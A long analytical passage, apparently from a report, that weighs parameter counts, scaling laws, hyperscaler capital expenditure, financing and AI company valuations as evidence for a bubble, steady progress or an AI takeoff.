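Parameter counts then grew much faster than the computing used to train the models. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described Google models with up to a trillion parameters. In October, *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described an Alibaba model with ten trillion, trained on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) in about ten days. According to the paper, training GPT-3 took 10,000 GPUs and several months. Even if that means only two months, GPT-3 used more than a hundred times as many GPU-days as the Alibaba model, for a fifty-seventh of the parameters.

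As part of their method, Alibaba's researchers first trained a model whose layers all shared one set of parameters, then gave each layer its own copy and continued training. In a smaller test, copying raised the parameter count from about 90 million to 1.4 billion. Immediately after copying, the larger model behaved exactly like the smaller one, and the added parameters made a difference only with further training.

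The consultancy Omdia estimates in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) that the parameter counts of the largest models grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but have grown only about 5 percent a year since. At that rate, they grow about 28 percent in five years. Anyone judging AI by parameter counts would have missed most of the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra.

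### Gopher and Chinchilla

The amount of computation needed to train a model depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

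A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute and varied the size. The prediction error, or loss, was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones had seen too little text. They also fitted a formula to the results:

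loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as parameters are added, and the third shrinks as tokens are added. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. Adding parameters alone leaves the third term unchanged, so the gains eventually become negligible.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a model's parameter count and the amount of text it is trained on should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had been training most large models on around 300 billion tokens regardless of size. They were following earlier research that had used intermediate measurements from long training runs to estimate the results of shorter ones. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the recommended balance between parameters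 and text.

To test the conclusion, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model four times its size.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Compute by the formula, in operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
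| Score on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions | 60.0 percent | 67.6 percent |

Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tasks the researchers compared them on. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, so by the formula it used 46 percent more compute than Chinchilla. Some of Chinchilla's advantage could come from test questions in its larger training set, and the researchers had only two comparable runs at full scale. But the gains extended across many kinds of task, so leakage is unlikely to explain them all.

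*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so smaller models are cheaper to use. Commercial success can therefore push parameter counts down, because a developer who expects many customers may do better to train a smaller model on even more text, paying more for training and less for each use.

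Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would probably be a poor choice for any training budget below 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed that amount. The trillion-parameter models of 2021 were possible because they used only a small fraction of their parameters at a time.

### Total and active parameters

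A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. Doubling the number of experts can nearly double the parameter count while hardly changing the computation per token. Fedus and colleagues made maximising the parameter count their guiding design principle. The extra parameters helped, as some of their models trained up to seven times faster than dense ones on the same hardware.

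Such a model has two parameter counts. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process any one token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters for the model released in November, but only 52 billion active ones, about 5 percent. A dense model with the same total would need about 20 times as much compute to train on the same text, because N in the compute formula is the number of active parameters, and all of a dense model's parameters are active.

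The previous version had 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The total grew by 56 percent in less than a year, and the active count by 27 percent. A headline about passing a trillion parameters would describe the growth in the total, but the growth in the active count is a better guide to how much more computation the model does per token.

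Total parameter count still matters for a model's factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 percent for active parameters.

Neither count measures how much computation a model uses to produce an answer. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, and each added token requires another pass through the active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters that generates 100,000 tokens does about as much computation as one with 5 trillion that generates 1,000. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models for harder problems, but in Li's test GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than one percentage point above GPT-5.5. Li suggests that the Pro versions' advantage comes from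 further training and longer reasoning, with few additional stored facts.

### Undisclosed sizes

GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the parameter race to the pursuit of higher processor clock speeds, which had proved a dead end. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates from the speed and price of its successor, GPT-4o, that the newer model has about 200 billion, roughly an eighth as many, but adds that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

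Li's test of obscure facts was meant to estimate model size more accurately. Reasoning skills can be compressed into fewer parameters, but a model has to store facts it can't infer, such as a founding year. Li measured how scores rose with size among models of known size, then used that relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. In the current version of the paper, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, so an 8-point error changes the estimated size about threefold.

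The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely online. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a replication, found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that more than 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure the replicators did not trust either. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

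A rough guess can look like data once another paper cites it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at about 2 trillion parameters, citing Li, although Li's revised estimate is 1.1 trillion (range 0.3 to 3.4 trillion). Journalists have less evidence. Before GPT-6 appeared, TMTPost's Chinese-language article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* repeated a rumour that the model had 10 trillion parameters. It also wrongly attributed Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

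Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer has to reveal its size. Reuters' *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model* (2026) gives a figure of 1.6 trillion parameters for two Chinese models and relies on an unnamed source for MiniMax's plans.

| Model | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | Published by the developer |
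| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Open-weight model |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | Press report |
| MiniMax's planned model | 2.7 trillion | One unnamed source |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | Inferred from factual knowledge |
| GPT-6, before release | 10 trillion | Rumour |

### Larger and smaller models in the three scenarios

In July 2026 Reuters reported that analysts consider a trillion parameters a critical threshold for systems that carry out many steps without human help. The loss formula has no abrupt change at a trillion parameters, and it doesn't distinguish total from active parameters. In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) attributes the Chinese push towards larger models to lower costs and investor momentum. Lower costs would encourage larger models in any scenario.

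In a bubble, developers may build larger models than they can profitably run, partly because a record parameter count attracts attention. MiniMax was planning a second stock-market listing when news of its model came out. Under steady progress, models grow because budgets grow. The Chinchilla results imply that four times the compute justifies a dense model twice as large. A developer expecting takeoff might also train a very large model, to do research or to teach smaller models by having them imitate its output (distillation).

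A shift to smaller models is just as ambiguous. A company might shrink its models because it is short of money and needs to reduce running costs, or because it has found a better way to train them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with a model perhaps an eighth of its size, observers could tell from the models' continued improvement that training had got better, but not from the parameter count alone. During a takeoff, training methods might improve so quickly that each new model needs fewer parameters than the last.

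Learning only that the next leading model is twice as large, or half as large, should therefore barely change the odds someone gives to the three scenarios.

### Capability at a fixed size or cost

How much a model can do for its size is more informative than its parameter count alone. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, so a 10-billion-parameter model that matches a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year. The rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

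It also depends heavily on the ability being measured. Li calculates that if factual knowledge had followed the same trend, scores on obscure facts would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed parameter count. Across 100 open models, the actual rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* confirmed this result in every variation it tested, but rejected the size estimates for closed models. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but their factual knowledge has not measurably increased.

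Comparing models with the same number of active parameters helps, but a developer can still add experts or let the model reason for longer. Running cost reflects both, because extra experts take up memory and longer reasoning requires more computation. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much per token. In OpenAI's own results, Luna scored higher on only 9 of 23 benchmarks, but these included 7 of the 10 that tested agents and professional work. On recall from long documents, Luna scored 41.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 percent.

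Prices are an imperfect proxy for costs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that models with similar active parameter counts can have different prices, which also reflect providers' costs and market positioning. In a bubble, a developer might sell below cost to win customers, and the falling price would look like an efficiency gain. Open-weight models are easier to check because outsiders can run them and measure the computation directly.

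If the cost of a given capability halves at regular intervals, that fits steady progress, while ever shorter intervals would favour takeoff, as with the doublings of METR's time horizon. Rapid gains at a constant rate can still hurt investors, because a flagship model loses much of its pricing power when, a few months later, a model at a fifth of the price can do most of the same paid work.

Training compute, where it is known, helps show how much progress came from using more compute and how much came from better methods. If capability rises only as fast as the extra compute would predict, a collapse in investment would probably slow it sharply. If models trained with the same amount of compute improve at an increasing rate, the case for takeoff is stronger.

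Independent figures for training compute are hard to get. When developers disclose the inputs, Epoch AI estimates compute from the parameter count and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. For other models, it infers compute from benchmark performance. These inferred estimates assume a relation between compute and capability, so they cannot be used to test whether capability has begun to outpace compute.

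## Capital expenditure

Outsiders can rarely find out how much computing power went into a leading AI model, but listed companies have to publish what they spend on data centres and chips. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, came to just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was a record, and 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of their results (Fitzgerald, 2026).

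### From forecast to payment

Capital expenditure is recorded partway through a long process. A company forecasts demand several years ahead, then signs contracts for land, electricity and chips. Suppliers build and deliver, and the spending counts as capital expenditure around the time the company pays them. Revenue comes later, if the company finds customers.

Contracts settle much of next year's capital expenditure (capex) in advance. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not started. Some of these run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, although part of it pays for energy and inventory. Anyone who knew about these contracts would have learned little from another quarter of record capex.

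Capex can also change for reasons unrelated to demand. In October, Microsoft lowered its plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Rising prices, by contrast, increase capex. The rush to build has greatly inflated the cost of chips and electricity, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*, so record spending need not buy a record amount of computing power.

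The figure also depends on what the company counts. Published totals for Amazon's third quarter range from $75.8 billion to $78.7 billion, and its capital budget covers robots and satellites as well as data centres. Meta plans to rent data centres in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion to build, but it is providing only a fifth of the money. The rest is not counted in Meta's capex during construction, even though the sites are being built for Meta.

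Capital expenditure mostly reflects how much demand buyers expected when they signed the contracts and how much they feared running short of capacity. It does not measure what AI can do, because a chip costs the same regardless of how good the model running on it is.

### Why rivals build together

Fear of falling behind can produce record spending even when nobody expects a good return. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to build data centres. The table shows invented gains and losses for each company, in billions of dollars, compared with neither building.

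| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | A loses 20, B loses 20 | A gains 40, B loses 60 |
| A holds back | A loses 60, B gains 40 | No change for either |

If B holds back, A gains 40 by building and nothing by waiting. If B builds, A loses 20 by building too, but loses 60 by waiting because B takes its customers. Building is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B. So both build and lose 20, though they would have been better off if neither had built.

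On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not wait. Alphabet's investors worry both about overspending and about falling behind rivals by spending too little, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

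The loss of 60 could also come from an existing market rather than from missing out on a new one. Google's search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, but its growth had slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent. Alphabet partly blamed its own chatbot version of search, which still carries few advertisements. If people are going to ask chatbots instead of searching, Google would rather they used its own, so it could sensibly spend heavily on AI just to keep its existing customers.

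RAND's case for treating investment as an informed bet is weaker in a race like this. Both companies in the table are well informed and choose sensibly, yet together they lose $40 billion. An observer who sees them building cannot tell whether they expect a profit or are choosing the smaller loss.

The outcome changes if building becomes more expensive. Suppose higher borrowing costs raise the loss when both build from 20 to 70. If B builds, A now does better by holding back and losing 60. A deliberate cut by one of the large companies would therefore be more informative than yet another record, because it would suggest that the cost of building had overtaken the fear of being left behind. (It could also mean that the fear had faded.)

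### Railways, fibre and data centres

If AI progress is steady, capital expenditure sets records because customers keep wanting more computing power, which the companies rent out through their cloud divisions. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 39 percent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud.

Companies would want more chips in a takeoff, since AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so spending could not rise as fast as demand. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) mentions AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. During the first year or two of a takeoff, such shortages could keep capex close to its level under steady progress.

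In a bubble, investors fund record capital expenditure until they lose confidence. They have often done this for technologies that turned out to be useful, including the railways that Bernstein cited. Many of the companies that built the lines went bust (The Irish Times, *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?*, 2026).

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s followed the same pattern. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. Traffic did grow, but too many companies had built for the same customers, so prices collapsed while the debts remained. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Other companies bought cable cheaply and used it to carry later internet traffic. An investor who took the record spending of 1999 as a sign that the internet had a great future would have been right, but could still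 have lost everything on shares in the companies that did the spending.

*AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve drew the same comparison in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* and said the AI cycle might soon surpass the telecoms one. The Week cites a projection of $10 trillion in AI infrastructure spending between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of American national income a year, a larger share than electrification, the highways or the internet took.

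AI investors need demand to come sooner than railway builders did, because much of what they buy doesn't last as long. Rails and cables last for decades. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If demand comes ten years late, the buildings may still be useful, but most of the chips won't be. A crash would therefore leave less for later users than the telecoms crash did.

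### The third quarter of 2026

People can draw opposite conclusions from the results that the four companies published in October. The capex figures and plans below come from Fitzgerald. The free cash flow figures (cash from operations minus capex) come from the *Financial Times*, as reported by the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Capex, third quarter | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
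|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 18.6 |
| Total | 210.2 | 640 or more | 720–740 | −26.1 |

The *Financial Times* gave a lower capex total, $207 billion, mainly because it used a lower figure for Amazon. In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together produced $36.4 billion of free cash flow. This time, all three spent more than their operations brought in.

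Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent the day after its results, the worst one-day fall in the company's history, and it lost about $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell by about 7 percent, but Microsoft's rose in late trading after its results. Together, the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value.

Optimists and pessimists about AI spending can both find support in *AI capex boom* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. It said that AI spending was paying off, and also that investors doubted the boom could last. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled to $30.7 billion, its operating income had more than tripled, and it had $561 billion of orders still to fulfil. But some of the most profitable companies in the world could no longer pay for their data centres out of their own earnings.

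The fall in Alphabet's shares is poor evidence for either view, because profit and revenue both missed analysts' forecasts and search growth slowed at the same time. One fund manager blamed fears that AI was "cannibalizing the franchise", meaning that AI answers were replacing profitable searches. If that is right, the shares fell partly because people like using AI. A fall for that reason is little evidence of whether the technology works, and no evidence of whether it is close to improving itself.

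Google Cloud's growth is similarly hard to interpret. Alphabet has begun selling its own AI chips directly to other companies, and these sales contributed meaningfully to the division's revenue. Customers who buy chips for new data centres are also betting on future demand, so this revenue shows that the building boom is continuing, but not that people are using the new capacity.

Since then, the companies have mostly held to their plans while investors have grown more doubtful. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars that year. But PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a capex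 cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capex.

In early December, a Californian investment manager told the Los Angeles Times that AI valuations were "stretched", but that this did not necessarily mean a bubble was about to burst (*The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, 2026). In China, the technology-heavy STAR 50 share index had fallen about 40 percent from its midyear peak by late October, Sterling reports. American companies were announcing record capital expenditure in the same weeks, so a fall in AI shares in one market need not stop investment in another.

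### Spending against revenue

Capex is more informative when compared with AI revenue. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*, reported in November 2025 that AI revenue covered about one sixth of the industry's investment. Because data centres are supposed to earn their cost back over several years, this ratio matters less than how quickly the gap closes.

If investment stayed level and revenue doubled every year, revenue would catch up with investment in about 2.6 years. If revenue grew by 40 percent a year, the rate Jassy expects AWS to exceed in 2027 and 2028, catching up would take 5.3 years, and servers bought at the start would by then be close to the end of their useful lives. But the four companies' capex grew by 84 percent in a year, faster than revenue at AWS or Azure.

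A more careful test asks how much cash a data centre must earn each year to justify its price:

annual cash needed = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The amount an investment must bring in each year depends on its price, the return investors require and how many years it lasts. At a required return of 10 percent, $1 billion of servers with a six-year life must bring in about $230 million a year after running costs. For a $1 billion building that lasts 20 years, the figure is about $117 million.

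Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. If 65 percent of this goes to servers and the rest to buildings that last 20 years, the spending must add about $38 billion a year to Alphabet's cash flow. Google Cloud's operating income rose by at least $7.4 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $30 billion at an annual rate. That increase came largely from earlier, smaller spending, since Alphabet's capex a year ago was less than half its present rate.

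On this rough calculation, Alphabet's earlier data centres look like a good investment. The comparison leaves out the harm AI may be doing to search, and it includes profits from selling chips. It also can't show whether the much larger spending of 2026 will do as well. One investor told CNA that capex of $300 billion in 2027 could scare the market. If capex rises that far, the 2027 spending alone would have to add another $57 billion a year.

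The Week cites estimates that AI companies would need a combined $3.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to justify the build-out, equivalent to 9 percent of American output, and considers this unlikely. Still, there are signs of demand. A quarter of American businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13 percent a year earlier. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July. None planned to cut their AI budgets and 73 percent expected to raise them, though many expected to wait years for a payoff.

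If revenue kept falling short of these requirements, that would be good evidence for a bubble. Meeting them would be evidence for both steady progress and takeoff, but would do little to distinguish between them.

### Cash, debt and new shares

A company with negative free cash flow is investing more cash than its operations bring in, but it can still be profitable. A business that pays $6 billion for servers spends the cash at once but records the expense over six years, at $1 billion a year. This is how Alphabet could earn $26.2 billion in a quarter when its free cash flow was negative.

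One-off payments can also change how capex compares with operating cash flow. Alphabet's capex was 121 percent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter. But the company had just paid $5.2 billion for a European Commission fine from 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Without that payment, capex would have exceeded operating cash flow by $3.9 billion instead of $9.1 billion.

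Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, but it had also been negative before ChatGPT came out, at minus $23.5 billion in the 12 months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Free cash flow that becomes more negative for several years while revenue disappoints would be much stronger evidence of trouble than one bad quarter.

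The companies have turned to lenders and shareholders to cover the shortfall. The four borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, according to The Week, compared with $83 billion in all of 2025. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, and plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. Meta plans to raise $95 billion. Meta said in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

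A company can borrow without being in distress. Alphabet ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and marketable securities, enough to cover a $9.1 billion quarterly shortfall for seven years. Companies also borrow to fund projects they expect to be profitable, and one that expected a takeoff would have good reason to spend more than its own savings. Debt matters mainly because it makes weak demand more dangerous, since the company must make its payments on time even if customers arrive later than expected, whereas it could wait for them if it had built with its own cash.

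Much of the risk is outside the reported debt. The Federal Reserve found that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have more than $3 trillion of obligations beyond their combined debt, which should exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. Over $1 trillion of these obligations are leases that have not started. The other $2 trillion or more are contracts that commit a company to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and guarantees of the future value of equipment.

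In a typical arrangement, a large company agrees to rent a data centre for many years, and a smaller developer borrows against the lease to build it. The large company's balance sheet shows no new debt, but the company still owes the rent if demand fails. The Irish Times quotes the Federal Reserve's warning that the largest companies' exposure to a downturn may be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

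The $3 trillion total overstates the burden in one respect. UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* explains that the total is not discounted, so it is not directly comparable with debt. A lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years adds $100 billion to the total. At an interest rate of 6 percent, a company could cover those payments by setting aside about $57 billion today.

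Lenders' willingness to keep lending is a more useful sign than the amount they have already lent. Bonds for advanced computing made up about 31 percent of all borrowing by financially strong non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. After a recent fall in the market, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI exposure and some borrowers shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. If that reluctance spreads, companies may have to cut capex even if customers still want the capacity.

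### Idle chips and cancelled orders

If companies were building far more than anyone needed, much of their equipment should stand idle, but executives say it is being used. According to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". These are sellers' descriptions of their own products, but they are consistent with the growth in cloud revenue. The telecoms boom, by contrast, left large amounts of cable unused.

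Full data centres do not rule out a bubble, because computing power can be sold for less than it costs to provide. Some of the biggest customers are AI start-ups that pay with money from investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. If that funding stops, demand for computing power will fall.

A survey that counts only idle chips can also mislead, because it mixes two different cases. Chips may be sitting in a warehouse because the grid is slow to supply electricity, even if customers are waiting to use them. Chips that are plugged in but unused would instead suggest that the company overbuilt. The rental price of a chip helps distinguish the two cases, because a shortage of electricity should push it up and a shortage of customers should push it down.

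Cancelled orders would be more informative than idle chips, because cancelling usually costs money and signals that the company has changed its mind. Late deliveries caused the reduction in Microsoft's plan, so it does not count as a cancellation. Even a real cancellation would need an explanation, because a company might cancel after losing customers or lenders, after local opposition blocked a site, or after finding a way to do the same work with fewer chips. That last cause could arise under steady progress or in a takeoff.

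A cut in capital expenditure would also affect companies in opposite ways. Dan Taylor of the investment firm Man Group argues that the big technology companies need to control their spending for their shares to recover, while Nvidia and other chip makers need that spending to continue. He finds it hard to see how both could happen at once, according to *Jensen Huang'ın dönüşü yetmedi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. A fall in chip makers' shares after a cut would therefore not show that demand for AI had fallen.

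### The Azhar and Brookings gauges

In September 2025, the analyst Azeem Azhar launched a dashboard that combines readings like these into five gauges, each of which can be green, amber or red. He defines a bubble as a phase in which prices and investment rise rapidly and valuations drift away from realistic earning power. He classes zero or one red gauge as a boom, two as a reason for caution, and three or more as a bubble.

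In November 2025 only the gauge comparing investment with revenue was red, partly because Azhar had stopped including revenue forecasts and begun using actual figures for the previous 12 months. Nolan noted at the time that the companies still had solid finances and steady cash flow. A year later, three of the four largest spenders no longer had steady cash flow.

*Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), from the American research institute Brookings, proposes six indicators but no rule for combining them. It discloses that the institute's donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and says that donations do not influence its findings. The table shows which scenarios each indicator could help distinguish.

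| Gauge | List | Bubble or steady progress? | Takeoff or steady progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain on the economy | Azhar | Slightly; any boom causes some | Slightly |
| Investment compared with revenue | Both | Yes, if the gap persists | Slightly; spending may run ahead of revenue in a takeoff |
| Revenue growth | Azhar | Yes | Only if growth keeps accelerating |
| Valuations compared with earnings | Azhar | Yes | No |
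| Quality of funding | Azhar | Yes | No |
| Data-centre construction times | Brookings | Partly; delays postpone revenue | No; delays can occur in both |
| Adoption of AI | Brookings | Yes | Hardly; a takeoff could start inside AI companies |
| Prices of AI products | Brookings | Partly; low prices hurt sellers | No; both can make AI cheaper |
| Competition | Brookings | Partly; it limits profits | No |
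| Public trust | Brookings | Partly; distrust slows adoption | No |

Azhar's gauges often move together, so counting the red ones can overstate the evidence. If revenue growth slows, investment becomes larger relative to revenue, valuations become higher relative to earnings, and lenders ask for better terms. One disappointing year could therefore turn four gauges red. An analyst who multiplied their four likelihood ratios together would be counting much of the same evidence four times.

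Measures of capital expenditure are also bad at telling a bubble from a takeoff, because companies spend far ahead of their revenue in both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of capex exceeding operating cash flow at three of the four companies is 60 percent in a bubble, 30 percent under steady progress and 60 percent in a takeoff. If the three scenarios start out equally likely, observing this lowers the probability of steady progress to 20 percent and raises the probabilities of a bubble and a takeoff to 40 percent each. An investor who read it only as a warning of a crash would overlook the equal rise in the probability of a takeoff.

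Neither list includes a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. Capex could provide part of that measure if companies reported what share of their new computing capacity they rent to customers and what share their own AI systems use to run research. The second share should rise quickly in a takeoff. Alphabet's $51.4 billion covers both uses, along with the servers that run Google Search.

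## Funding rounds and valuations

AI developers rent much of the computing power in the new data centres and pay for it partly with investors' money. In November 2026 OpenAI raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. That valuation was 47 percent higher than in March, when the company raised $122 billion. A week later its rival Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

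### The price of the newest shares

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The headline valuation assumes that every other share is worth as much as the new ones:

valuation = price of one new share × total number of shares

Suppose a start-up with 90 million shares creates 10 million more and sells them for $100 each. It raises $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, although nobody has offered to buy the other 90 million shares at that price.

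The new investors often get protections that founders and employees lack. A common one is a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company. If a buyer pays $2 billion for the start-up, the new investors can take out their $1 billion, which leaves about $11 for each of the older shares. Without the preference, every share would get $20. This makes the new shares worth more than the old ones, so the headline valuation overstates what the whole company is worth. A struggling company can keep its valuation up by offering stronger protections instead of a lower price.

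The buyers may also be unusually optimistic. Investors paid $15 billion for about 1.2 percent of OpenAI. Those who thought the price was too high could decline to buy, but they could not easily bet against the company because its shares are not publicly traded.

Valuations also depend on which shares are counted. Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The higher figure includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* explains. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and headlines put the company at $2 trillion, which fits the larger count. On 3 December the shares reached a record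 $122.18, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gave a market value of $1.63 trillion, which fits the smaller count. Together, the two reported valuations suggest that Anthropic lost almost a fifth of its value, when its share price had risen by almost 10 percent.

### One price, opposite beliefs

OpenAI had originally sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If we ignore the time value of money, one investor could justify that price by giving OpenAI a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $14 trillion, and another by giving it a 50 percent chance of becoming worth $2.8 trillion, with the company otherwise becoming worthless in both cases. The first investor is betting on something like takeoff, while the second needs only steady progress and a good share of the market. A third might expect neither and buy, as people do in a bubble, because someone else will probably pay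 more next year.

Changes in valuation are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion between March and November. If all investors reasoned like the first one, their estimate of the chance of a $14 trillion outcome rose from about 6 percent to 9 percent. If they all reasoned like the second, their estimate of the chance of a $2.8 trillion outcome rose from 30 percent to 45 percent. Falling interest rates or a fashion for AI shares could also have raised the valuation without changing either estimate.

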